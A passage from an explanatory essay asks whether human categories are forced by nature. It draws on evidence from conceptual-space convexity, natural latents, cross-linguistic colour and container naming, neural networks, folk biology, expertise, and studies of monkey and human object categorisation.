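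For concepts, the equivalent of the range of vowels is a *conceptual space*, in which more similar things are closer together. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of such a space, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. If two shades are red, every shade on the line between them is also red, so a few examples can teach someone much of the concept. In *Natural Concepts and the Economics of Cognition and Communication*, Gärdenfors argues that convexity also helps people mean the same thing when they use the same word.

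Convexity is also useful for combining concepts, one of thirteen operations on concepts listed in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026). The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, so if "red" and "round" are convex, "red and round" is too, though "red or round" usually is not. Rewording a concept does not change the shape of its region, so convexity avoids the problem that made Armstrong's rule about "and" and "or" fail.

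"Grue" is not convex in any known similarity space. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" could draw a space in which "grue" was convex and "green" was not. Douven and Gärdenfors can reply that psychologists derive similarity spaces from people's judgements, which agree well across many people and domains, and that nobody judges similarity the way the "grue" space requires. But then the theory starts from a human sense of similarity. The shape of colour space, for instance, depends partly on the light-sensitive cells of the human eye.

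Convexity also rules out too little, as Douven and Gärdenfors acknowledge, because any flat cut through colour space leaves a convex region on each side. Choosing a typical example for each concept and assigning every point to the nearest one always gives convex regions in an ordinary space, but it doesn't settle which categories to use, because an example can be typical only of a category that already exists. Douven and Gärdenfors therefore add a condition from work by Terry Regier and colleagues, that members of a category should be as similar as possible to one another and as different as possible from non-members. The score for a set of categories is the sum of the similarities of all pairs within a category, plus the sum of the dissimilarities (1 minus the similarity) of all pairs in different categories.

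The best level under this formula depends on how the researcher scales similarity. In the earlier example of the boxer, poodle, cat and chair, take similarities of 0.9 between the dogs, 0.6 between either dog and the cat, and 0.1 between any animal and the chair. Counting each pair once, "animals and a chair" scores 4.8, and "dogs, a cat and a chair" scores 4.4. Squaring all the similarities keeps the pairs in the same order but changes the scores to 4.5 and 5.06, so the second grouping now wins. This happens because the formula favors grouping a pair only when its similarity is above 0.5, and squaring lowers the similarity between either dog and the cat from 0.6 to 0.36.

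Douven and Gärdenfors allow that there may be more than one best design. A perfectly symmetrical colour space would have many, because rotating one good set of categories would produce another. Real colour space is irregular, which removes most of these alternatives, but some partitions that look quite different from the best one still score almost as well. They use this to explain why categories differ between cultures without being arbitrary. On this account, good design can nearly force a family of category systems, while the choice within that family remains contingent.

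Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, looked for convexity in neural networks. In one test, they marked ten points on the line between the representations of two images that a network put in the same class, then counted how many of those points the rest of the network also put in that class. They used an image network that had learned by self-supervised training and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Convexity was well above what random class assignments would give, and further training on the labels generally increased it. In the final layer, the way such networks choose a class mathematically guarantees convexity on this test, so only the earlier layers are informative.

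In that study, classes that were more convex before training on labels tended to have higher accuracy afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the measure. Being more convex than random assignments is also weak evidence that the categories are forced, because other sensible ways of dividing the same photographs, which were not examined, might be just as convex.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

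In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the researcher John Wentworth made a stronger claim with three parts. First, for most physical systems, only a small amount of information about the system is relevant to things far away from it. For example, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but one needs only the gear's angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Second, summaries of this information are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of other minds would learn to use approximately the same concepts.

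Wentworth regards the first two parts as empirical claims and the third as partly mathematical. The first part could easily be true without the second. Gears and temperatures are favourable examples, but a fish fork's place at the table matters a great deal to people even though it has little physical effect on the room.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result that bears on the third part. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but may explain those observations by different *latents*, quantities they infer rather than observe. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

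She has this guarantee if her latent meets two conditions, which make it a *natural latent*. The first is *mediation*, which means that once she knows the latent, one part of the observations gives her no further information about another part. The second is *redundancy*, which means that she can work out the latent from any single part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. She can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, the detailed motions in one chunk give her almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

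The proof assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything that the parts have in common. Each part alone determines Alice's latent, so the information in her latent is common to all the parts, and Bob's latent must contain it. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would be enough, because Bob could use one of the parts as his latent, and Alice would then need to recover hers from that part.

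Suppose one glimpse of an animal from the earlier set shows its covering, another shows its limbs, and neither shows its colour. The animal's kind (bird or fish) is a natural latent, because either glimpse reveals it and it accounts for the whole connection between them. Bob can work out what Alice means by "bird" even if he thinks in terms of red birds, blue birds, red fish and blue fish. But if both glimpses also show colour, kind alone no longer satisfies mediation, because the glimpses have colour in common too, and the natural latent becomes kind and colour together. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob can translate certain information, but not that they will draw the same boundaries or name things at the same level. The information it covers depends on how they divide up what they see, and the proof assumes they divide it up the same way.

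Natural latents do not always exist, and in practice most interesting ones are approximate. The theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is more common, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and knowing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

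However, a similar guarantee does not hold in general for two agents whose predictions are merely close, and real learners are never identical. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood also showed that an earlier proof in the related mathematics was wrong, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaced it.

### Murphy and Medin's objection

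Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that lists of features cannot explain what makes categories coherent, because people need a theory to decide which features to list. Plums and lawnmowers share endless features, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and weighing less than 10,001 kilograms. Nobody would list these, because people already have an idea of what matters about fruit and machines. People can also use a theory to place a case in a category without any matching feature. Someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully dressed may conclude that the guest is drunk, though nobody's list of features for "drunk" includes this behavior.

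The objection applies to the eight animals. The list had three features because someone thought covering, limbs and colour were worth including, but any of the 256 possible subsets of the animals could count as a feature. If the list contains all 256 with equal weight, sorting by kind has the same category utility as any other division into two groups of four, by the same symmetry as in Watanabe's theorem.

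Corter and Gluck reply that people can learn which features go with which categories without a theory of why, as they do with invented drawings and in everyday superstitions. They also accept a reviewer's suggestion that theories may help select the relevant features, after which a statistical process could form the categories. This is sensible, but it concedes much of the objection. The experimenters who invented the drawings also chose which parts would vary, so the participants had only a few features to consider.

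The other accounts do not need a list of features, but each requires an equivalent choice elsewhere. The information bottleneck requires a choice of Y, the variable that the categories should preserve information about. Douven and Gärdenfors take their similarities from human judgements, which already reflect whatever theories or instincts shaped them. For natural latents, one has to decide how to divide the observations into parts. Dividing photographs into patches of pixels is at least fairly neutral, since nobody has to specify features such as wings. But many of the features that Murphy and Medin had in mind, such as what a thing is for, are not visible in any patch.

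A category can depend on a theory without being arbitrary, because theories can be wrong. Someone whose theory of animals put colour first would expect red birds to resemble red fish in other ways, and would repeatedly find that they don't. Learners who correct their theories against the same evidence may come to agree on which features matter, and then on the categories. This argument is weaker when a theory is mainly about what people want from things, as with fish forks, because no observation would show learners with other needs that their theory was wrong.

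## Evidence from people of different languages, cultures and training

If a category is forced, people should share it whatever their language, surroundings or job. Sharing it doesn't prove that it is forced, since having human eyes and human needs could also lead people to agree. Disagreement between people who see equally well is therefore more informative than agreement. Colour is the best-measured case, because researchers can show the same colours to people anywhere.

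### Colour names across languages

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add colour words in a fairly fixed order, first separating dark from light, then adding red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then the other basic colours. In the later World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies, named 330 colour chips that varied in hue and lightness. Later work by Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, which *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) summarises, found that a limited set of naming patterns recurs across languages. Speakers agree strongly on the names in some regions of colour space and much less in the zones between them.

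In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether these naming systems come close to the limit set by the information bottleneck, which trades off the complexity of a set of categories against the information they preserve. In their model, a speaker sees a colour and names it, and a listener works out from the word which colours the speaker might mean. The colours are points in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

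Every language came close to the limit. To check whether almost any naming system would do so, the researchers moved each language's categories around the hue circle, one column of the grid at a time, producing 39 altered versions. In 93% of the languages, the real system beat all 39, and in the rest it beat most of them. The position of the borders matters because the chips are spread unevenly through CIELAB, with the yellows standing out most. If colour space were perfectly symmetrical, moving the categories would have made no difference.

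The model also explains much of the variation between languages by changing only β, the amount of complexity that speakers accept for one more bit of information. The best-fitting values averaged about 1.03. Very small increases in β add categories to the ideal system, and each new category emerges gradually. For example, Agarabi and Dyimini both have six major colour categories, but speakers of Dyimini have a clear category for blue, while speakers of Agarabi agree on it much less. In the model, Agarabi has a slightly lower β, so its speakers' disagreement about blue is compatible with an efficient system.

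The model has two weaknesses. It relies on an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, which the researchers derived from the naming data. To guard against circularity, they tested the model on languages left out of the estimate, but the fit was worse when they assumed that people need all colours equally often. The model also gets the beginning of the sequence wrong. It predicts that yellow should emerge first, but the simplest systems in the survey have categories for black, white and red, and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and her colleagues suggest that these languages may have developed systems that are reasonably efficient but not the best available.

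### Efficient systems that no language uses

Being close to the limit of efficiency only weakly constrains how a system names colours. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems with three to ten categories each. For each category they picked a random colour chip as the typical example, and the closer a colour was to that chip, the more likely it was to get the category's name. All of these systems were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages, yet 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey.

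This seems to conflict with the 93% result, probably because the two comparisons use different alternatives. Moving a language's categories along the grid probably makes some of them less compact in CIELAB, because the grid is uneven there. Carlsson's random categories are compact wherever they fall. Efficiency therefore seems to require each category to contain similar-looking colours, but to have little effect on where the categories fall.

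Neural networks also divide up colours efficiently when they are trained to communicate about them. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a guessing game. One network received a chip from the survey and sent one of 1,024 possible words. The other received the word and two chips, and had to pick the chip the first network had received. The training did not specify how to divide up the colours or reward a small vocabulary, and there were enough words to give each of the 330 chips its own. But in all 60 successful games, the networks developed systems close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, with about the same range of complexity as human languages.

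The networks even gave up some accuracy for simplicity. In one version of the game, the most successful pair picked the right chip 98.8% of the time with a system of 2.68 bits, while the simplest system the researchers found with a perfect score needed 3.75 bits. When the researchers let the networks send continuous signals instead of separate words, the systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. The researchers concluded that efficient colour categories are a general property of communication with separate words and do not depend on human biology. This conclusion is too strong, because the networks received the colours as CIELAB coordinates, which engineers designed to approximate human vision. The networks' categories also differed somewhat from human ones, as expected if many different systems are efficient.

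Carlsson and colleagues simulated colour naming passed down through generations of speaker networks. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples of the previous speaker's naming, played a colour game with a listener, and then produced examples for its successor. The first generation started with random names. The final systems were about as efficient as the artificial ones in the earlier comparison, but tended to be more like real languages. Learning without communication, or communication without new generations, did not produce this result as clearly. So human colour words may have to be easy to learn from a limited number of examples, as well as useful in conversation.

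People's needs and history narrow the choice further. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) developed a method for inferring how often speakers need to refer to each colour. Across 130 languages, they found that speakers needed to refer to some regions of colour space 30 times more often than others. A community's needs may depend on what it makes and trades. Chaabouni's team cites a report that the Tsimané, a non-industrialised community, use colour terms only to tell familiar artificial objects apart, whereas English speakers use them for objects of all kinds.

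A language's existing colour words also affect which categories it develops next. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) compared vocabularies that grew one term at a time with vocabularies of the same size built from scratch. The ones that grew reached a smaller share of the possible efficient systems, because the old categories influenced where a new one could go. Two communities with the same eyes and the same needs could therefore end up with different colour words that work equally well, which would make those categories contingent. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* found that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades while staying close to the limit of efficiency, which would be unlikely if the categories had drifted at random.

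### Colour borders without colour words

Colour categories may instead come from learning to see, before anyone talks about colour. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that had been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, but not to name colours.

The researchers froze the network and replaced its last layer with a new one, which they trained to sort pictures of coloured words. Each class contained colours from one narrow band of the hue circle. They then checked which classes the network assigned to colours between the bands. They repeated this many times, with between four and nine classes, moving the bands slightly each time. The borders between classes should have moved with the bands if the network encoded hue as a smooth continuum, but stayed in place if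 it already had colour categories.

The borders mostly stayed in place, at about seven points on the hue circle. The results overlapped 74% with a simulation of a network that had fixed colour categories, and 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved freely. A second method started from random sets of seven borders and searched for the set that the network could learn most easily. The resulting borders were in nearly the same places, except for the one between green and turquoise. The researchers then gave ten people a similar task, matching colours on a screen to one of seven coloured discs, and the human borders largely agreed with the network's.

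The same type of network did not develop human-like colour borders when the researchers trained it on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. So the photographs alone did not produce the borders, although a further analysis suggested that the mix of colours in them was partly responsible. The original network's training also reflected human choices and human vision, because people had chosen the photographs and the 1,000 object classes, and cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes.

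Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, compared versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, with networks trained only on images. In each trial, the network had to pick the odd one out from four images of the same shape. Two were in the colour being tested, and the other two were in typical examples of two different basic colours, such as red and orange. If the network picked the orange shape, that counted as a vote for grouping the test colour with red. Repeating this for every pair of eight basic colours gave each test colour a category.

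The image-only networks matched human categories on three quarters to four fifths of the chips. CLIP matched up to 89% when Akbarinia tested only its image-processing part, and up to 95% when its language part chose among colour words. This suggests that language adjusts categories that mostly form without it. However, CLIP also learned from a different, much larger set of images, so the captions may not explain all the improvement.

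Akbarinia also tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same set of about four million images for different tasks. Human-like colour categories appeared mainly in networks trained to recognise objects, classify scenes or divide a picture into meaningful regions. They were weaker in networks trained to judge three-dimensional layout, and absent in networks trained to remove noise or reconstruct the image. Scene classification produced human-like colour categories here but not in the earlier study, perhaps because the networks in that study only had to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones.

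Networks whose colour categories disagreed could still have similar underlying responses to colour. They diverged only at the step that keeps the strongest response and discards the others. Similarly, in the earlier example of the boxer, the poodle and the cat, viewers who agreed on every similarity could still draw different categories.

### What communication and perception each explain

The communication account explains why one language has three major colour categories and another has eleven, why speakers disagree about colours in certain zones, and how vocabularies can change while staying useful. But it assumes, rather than explains, how similar colours look to people. The perception account gives a reason why some borders would stand out before anyone names them. It also fits de Vries and colleagues' report of a patient who had trouble naming colours but could still categorise them.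 But it doesn't explain why some languages have more colour words than others, since speakers of languages with few presumably recognise objects as well as anyone else.

The success of communication models does not prove that communication created the categories. De Vries and colleagues point out that people tend to talk about colours that are useful for dealing with objects, so a model that accounts for how often people mention each colour may reflect the demands of object recognition. The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts, in which perception makes some borders more likely and communication affects how many of the resulting categories get names.

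### Containers with different names and similar likenesses

Artefacts are a harder test because they have a shape, a material and a use as well as a colour. English speakers call a seat for one person a "chair" and a seat for several a "sofa". Chinese speakers divide seats by softness instead, and use *yizi* for hard seats without upholstery. These differences in naming do not by themselves show that the two groups see furniture differently.

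Barbara Malt and her colleagues tested that kind of conclusion in 1999, in the container study that Lupyan cites. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named 60 household containers and judged how similar the containers were to one another. The names differed substantially between the languages, but the similarity judgements were much more alike.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) used a larger set of 192 photographs of containers. The names came from 32 people who spoke only Dutch, 30 who spoke only French, and 30 who spoke both. A separate group of 65 Dutch speakers sorted the photographs into piles by overall qualities, and the researchers used the piles to measure similarity. They used the Dutch similarities for French too, because an earlier study had found only minor differences between speakers of different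 languages.

Dutch and French both came close to the information-bottleneck limit. For comparison, the researchers created 10,000 alternatives to each language by shuffling which containers its words applied to. The average inefficiency was 0.29 for the Dutch alternatives and 0.31 for the French ones, compared with 0.16 for real Dutch and 0.18 for real French. Each real language was more efficient than all of its alternatives. This is an easy test to pass, because shuffling puts containers that look nothing alike under one word. The artificial colour systems suggest that many sensible groupings would also score well.

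A difference between Dutch and French shows how much the theory leaves undetermined. French speakers distinguish a *bouteille* from a *flacon*, but Dutch has no matching distinction. The researchers calculated an ideal system for each language, and both systems included the distinction. Yet Dutch speakers communicate about containers roughly as efficiently as French speakers do.

The bilingual speakers are informative because each used both sets of words with the same visual system and the same experience of household objects. Their naming in Dutch and French was more alike than that of monolingual Dutch and French speakers, and about as efficient. A second language can therefore shift the boundaries between a person's word categories without any change in the objects or any obvious loss of efficiency.

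Goodman's objection to similarity still applies. The instructions for the sorting task were to ignore what was inside the containers, so contents could not affect the piles, though they may well affect what people call a container at home. The results show that speakers of different languages can see the same overall likeness when asked to look for it, but not that they use it for every purpose.

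### Plants and animals

Living kinds depend less on human design than containers do. Berlin found that people in traditional societies usually give their basic names to groups of plants and animals that roughly match a biologist's genus, such as oaks or woodpeckers. Medin and Waxman's *Conceptual organization* describes two explanations. Berlin thought that nature has breaks so plain that anyone would notice them, and called these groups "beacons on the landscape of biological reality". The anthropologist Scott Atran attributed the agreement to universal features of the human mind.

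Agreement between cultures does not show which of these explanations is right, since both predict it. Agreement between villagers and biologists supports Berlin's case somewhat more, because biologists use dissection and genetics as well as the naked eye. But scientific taxonomy grew out of everyday naming, so the two are not fully independent.

Berlin's level is narrower than the "tree" and "fish" that Rosch's students treated as basic. Medin and Waxman suggest two possible reasons besides the students' ignorance of nature. The students may have lived among fewer species, so that "bird" and "fish" were precise enough. The difference may instead come from the methods, since Berlin relied mainly on names and Rosch more on perceptual tasks.

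John Coley, Douglas Medin and their colleagues, working with Atran, tried to settle this by giving the same kind of task to Northwestern University undergraduates, who knew little about nature, and Itza' Maya from the Guatemalan rain forest, who knew a great deal about it. Each person was told that one kind of living thing has some property, for example that downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, and judged how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it too. Confidence should stay fairly high up to the basic level and fall sharply above it. The sharp fall should therefore come between "all birds" and "all animals" if the basic level is "bird", and between "all woodpeckers" and "all birds" if it is "woodpecker".

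Among both the students and the Maya, confidence fell sharply above the level of "woodpecker", as Berlin's theory predicted. The Maya judged local species and expressed their confidence in words instead of numbers. The students' result was surprising because people like them call an oak a "tree" and recognise it fastest as one, yet they apparently expect oaks to share hidden properties that other trees lack. They may have learned that the narrower names mark real biological kinds without being able to tell many of those kinds apart. The level that seems basic therefore depends on whether someone is naming a thing or reasoning about its hidden properties.

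The two groups also reasoned differently. Students relied on similarity, so they thought that a disease of sparrows was more likely to affect robins than pheasants. The Maya sometimes gave the same answers but explained them with ecological knowledge. In Medin and Waxman's hypothetical example, they might say that sparrows and robins both eat an insect that could carry the disease. People can therefore agree about a category while knowing different things about it.

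Languages also show some regularity in how they name broader groups of animals. In 1984, the anthropologist Cecil Brown compared 144 languages and proposed that languages add general animal words in stages. Words for fish, birds and snakes come first, in any order, followed by words for mammals and for "wugs", meaning worms and small insects. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated a series of efficient ways to divide animals, using features that people had listed for familiar kinds, and the series matched parts of Brown's sequence. This evidence is weaker than the colour results because critics have questioned the accuracy of Brown's data, and because the calculation started from what people already notice about animals.

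### Expertise and the basic level

The difference between Berlin's villagers and Rosch's students suggests that the basic level depends on what people know, as it seemed to for the airplane mechanic in Rosch's experiments. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor examined this by testing bird experts and dog experts on both birds and dogs, so that each expert also served as a novice. The experts showed the usual advantage for words like "bird" and "dog" outside their own subject. Within it, they used more specific names much more often, and they could confirm that a picture showed a particular kind about as quickly as that it showed a bird or a dog. The basic level no longer had its usual advantage there, although everyone saw the same animals.

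*Parts in object concepts* (Murphy, 1991) describes a theory that helps explain the change. A category is basic when it is both informative, meaning that it carries a lot of information about its members, and distinctive, meaning that its members are easy to tell from those of neighbouring categories. For most people, narrow categories such as "two-door sedan" are informative but not distinctive. Experts know more about these categories and notice more of the differences between them, so the categories become distinctive too.

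Murphy also tested whether a basic level requires shared parts, such as legs or handles. He made coloured paper shapes that had almost no parts and differed in size, colour, texture and edge. He arranged these features so that the middle of three levels was both informative and distinctive, and a basic level appeared there despite the lack of parts. In later experiments, features like colour and texture could strengthen the middle level's advantage when they agreed with the parts, or remove it when they did not. Many parts of artefacts exist to suit human hands, but a learner without hands might still have a basic level. Which level it was would depend on what the learner knew and could tell apart.

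### Differences within one community

Studies of whole languages average over their speakers, which can hide a lot of disagreement. The Hadza of Tanzania are an extreme case. According to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and "don't know" was the most common response. The group as a whole gave each tile an average of 8.1 different names. Even so, when one person gave several tiles the same name, the tiles fell entirely within a single widespread colour category 74% of the time. The community collectively had all of these categories, though no individual did.

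Somali speakers showed a milder version of the same pattern. They named 88% of the tiles, and 85% of their groupings fell within a single widespread category. The tiles varied in saturation, or how vivid their colours were, and people may find vivid colours easier to name. *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* (Witzel, 2016) offers this as a simpler explanation for some of the Hadza results than the idea that the categories were available to everyone before the words became common.

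People in a large industrial society also often disagree about the meanings of ordinary nouns. In 2023, Louis Marti and colleagues asked people to judge the similarity and features of common animals and of politicians. They grouped people who gave similar answers, then estimated how many versions of each concept exist in the population, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. They found at least ten to thirty versions for common nouns. People were mostly unaware of this variation and overestimated how many others shared their version.

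People with different versions of "penguin", among the thirty, could still agree about which birds in a zoo are penguins, even if one thinks of penguins as more like ducks and another as more like seals. The study therefore suggests that people differ more in what they consider similar than their everyday use of words reveals.

### Which parts vary most

Names and the boundaries between them vary most. Dutch lacks a distinction that French makes, efficient colour systems can take many forms, and bilingual speakers shift their boundaries without becoming worse at seeing containers. The basic level also varies, but more predictably, because it tends to become more specific as people learn more. The same students can also favour one level for naming and another for reasoning. The hierarchy seems more stable. The Itza' Maya and the students both treated woodpeckers as a natural group within the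 birds, though they knew very different things about them.

Similarity varies least between language groups, at least for containers. Marti's results are a reason for caution, because two groups can have nearly the same average similarities while the people within each group differ considerably. It is also unclear why the averages agree. The cause could be similar images and tasks, or a shared human visual system, which is built into the measurements in the colour studies.

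## Evidence from monkeys, infants and the brain

Monkeys and young infants have no words for what they see, so any visual category they share with human adults is evidence against language as its source. But monkeys also have eyes like ours and similarly organised visual brains, so agreement between the two species doesn't show whether a category comes from the images or from primate anatomy.

### Teaching monkeys to sort pictures

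Earlier researchers had taught monkeys one or two distinctions at a time, such as cats against dogs or trees against everything else. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues (2026) taught three adult rhesus macaques more than ten sorting rules (26 tasks, counting variants) in about 315,000 trials. On each trial, the monkey dragged a picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes. The picture then reappeared under the correct box, and the monkey got juice if it had chosen correctly. The monkeys had to work out the rule from this feedback.

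The three monkeys first learned to separate animate from inanimate things in 96 grey pictures without backgrounds. All of them beat chance on the first day and reached about 90% correct within days. They were almost always right about typical examples, such as monkeys and people, but did poorly on a coiled snake and on a roast chicken, which the researchers counted as inanimate. Within a few days each, the monkeys also learned to separate natural from man-made things, mammals from reptiles and amphibians, humans from monkeys, and tools from electronics. They learned all these rules at about the same speed, although "human or monkey" is a much finer distinction than "animate or inanimate". Learning speed therefore did not show that any one level of category was basic.

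The monkeys might have memorised the pictures, so the researchers retested three of the rules with colour photographs from THINGS, a large database of object images. They trained the monkeys on 100 photographs for each rule, then showed them about 1,500 to 3,600 new ones, once each. The monkeys sorted 75 to 93% of the new photographs correctly. They generally did about as well on kinds of object that were missing from the training set as on kinds they had practised.

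No single cue explained this success. The monkeys could still pick out animals shown as silhouettes, with no visible eyes or fur, and could tell natural from man-made things without colour. But they failed on scrambled images that keep only an object's texture and rough form, even though people can reliably tell which of those images came from animals. *Curvilinear features are important for animate/inanimate categorization in macaques* (Yetter, Robert and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys with very little training could sort 1,000 new pictures by animacy, and that curved features helped them. Monkeys may therefore be able to sort animals from objects by a combination of visible features, without understanding what it means to be alive.

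### Why random groups matter

The experimenters could have rewarded any labelling of the pictures. If training were the only thing that made one labelling better than another, the monkeys should have learned a random one as easily as "animate or inanimate". Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one task, they assigned each of 96 pictures to a box at random. In the other, they assigned whole kinds of thing at random, 16 to each box, so all pictures of deer, for example, went to the same box.

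The monkeys gradually learned both random tasks, but more slowly than the real rules. After learning where each kind of thing went, they also did worse on new pictures of those kinds than on new pictures under the real rules. This is probably because resemblance helps with a real rule but gets in the way of a random one. A monkey that has learned where deer go can use this to place a squirrel if all animals go in the same box, but not if the squirrel belongs in the other one.

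There are about 300 million ways to divide 32 kinds of thing into two groups of 16, and the ugly duckling theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. The monkeys nevertheless favoured divisions that people also find natural. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on the study, Wang connects this result to Rosch's claim that human categories are not arbitrary conventions.

However, a random division is a weak comparison, like the shuffled container names in the study of Dutch and French. The monkeys might have learned "round or long" as quickly as "animate or inanimate". To show that the human division is forced, someone would have to search the other 300 million divisions for unfamiliar ones that are just as easy to learn. The monkeys could also have inherited their preference, or, since they were 11 to 13 years old, acquired it from years of looking at things.

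### Rules that monkeys could not generalise

Zhang and colleagues also looked for rules that monkeys could not extend to new pictures. The monkeys could separate indoor from outdoor scenes, and things bigger than a chair from smaller ones, whatever their size on the screen. But they scored only 46 to 64% when separating fire-related things, such as cigarettes and fire engines, from water-related things, such as bathtubs and paddles. They performed at chance when separating objects associated with Western culture, such as violins and doughnuts, from Eastern ones, such as chopsticks and dumplings. By the end of training they scored 77% and 88% on the practice pictures for these two rules, so they had probably memorised many of those pictures.

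People sorted the new pictures almost perfectly under both rules. Cigarettes and fire engines don't look alike, so grouping them depends on knowing what they do. The cultural rule also requires some knowledge of human history and customs. The people in the study were students and staff at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who were presumably familiar with both chopsticks and violins. A learner with only the pictures could lack these two categories even if it saw perfectly well.

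Neural networks trained without text had similar trouble. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's representations of the practice pictures, then tested it on the new ones. The networks trained without text scored 53 to 75% on fire against water and 46 to 60% on West against East, while CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, beat chance on both. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors was closest to that of networks trained without text, and the humans' was closest to that of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP2. As with colour, though, CLIP's larger set of pictures may explain part of the difference.

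Pictures that were hard for monkeys tended to be hard for people, but the correlations were only moderate, from 0.30 to 0.43 depending on the rule. One of the study's reviewers thought it was unclear whether the two species were applying the same rules. In reply, the researchers planned to check whether people were slower on the pictures that monkeys consistently got wrong.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, of over 200 networks with macaques, Tsimané adults, and American adults and children. In every task, the viewer matched a sample to one of the choices. The tasks tested, in order of increasing abstraction, similarity in appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things. The more abstract the task, the more the choices of both networks and monkeys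 differed from those of human adults. Yet the networks' similarity structures had something in common with those of every human group, so a network may encode much of what people see but use it differently.

According to the abstract of *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), larger networks were sometimes more human-like with shapes and relations, but could be less human-like in how they grouped things by meaning.

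Some researchers think that only humans encode regular shapes, such as squares, by rules like "four equal sides". In an earlier study, people spotted an odd shape more easily when the shapes were regular, but baboons did not. In *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of monkeys, preschool children and adults from non-industrialised communities, using three measures of how different two shapes are. One imitated early visual processing, one later visual processing, and one compared lists of properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

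The property lists helped predict the choices of every group, including the monkeys. In the matching task, the lists had a weight of 0.50 for monkeys and 0.51 for Tsimané adults, while later visual processing had a much smaller weight for monkeys (0.76) than for the adults (3.77). Li and colleagues suggest that much of the effect comes from recognising rotated shapes, which would also make a viewer sensitive to properties like right angles, so the result does not prove that monkeys think in rules.

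### Similarity without a rewarded rule

A monkey that learns to sort animals from objects for juice can see a difference between them, but this doesn't show that it treats animals as alike without a reward. A person can learn to sort playing cards by whether the number is prime, but doesn't normally see a deck that way. The monkeys in Zhang's study also learned random groups, which nobody would count among the monkeys' visual concepts.

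Evidence about which things look similar without prompting has to come from tasks that don't teach a category. In *Do monkeys see the way we do?*, Cherian, Jacob and Arun (2026) had three monkeys find one odd picture among three identical ones. The search takes longer when the odd picture resembles the others, so search time measures similarity. The researchers tested all 28 pairs from a small set of animate and inanimate objects and compared the monkeys' results with those of 12 people. The correlation was 0.83, and both species treated the animate things as similar to one another.

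This is good evidence that monkeys see animals as alike without being rewarded for grouping them, although 28 pairs can reveal only coarse similarities. People also confuse mirror images and notice a figure's overall shape faster than the small shapes that make it up, but the same study found neither effect in the monkeys.

Brain recordings don't require a sorting task. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) compared monkey and human brain responses to the same 92 pictures of objects, animals, faces and body parts. The responses came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual processing. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in two animals, and the human data from brain scans of four people. The monkeys and people all kept their eyes on a fixed point, and the people also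 had to watch for colour changes there.

Neurons in different brains can't be paired up, so the researchers calculated how much the response patterns differed between every pair of pictures within each species, then compared the results across species. The 4,186 values for monkeys had a correlation of 0.49 with those for humans. In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters within the animate group. Human and animal faces fell in the same cluster even though they look quite different.

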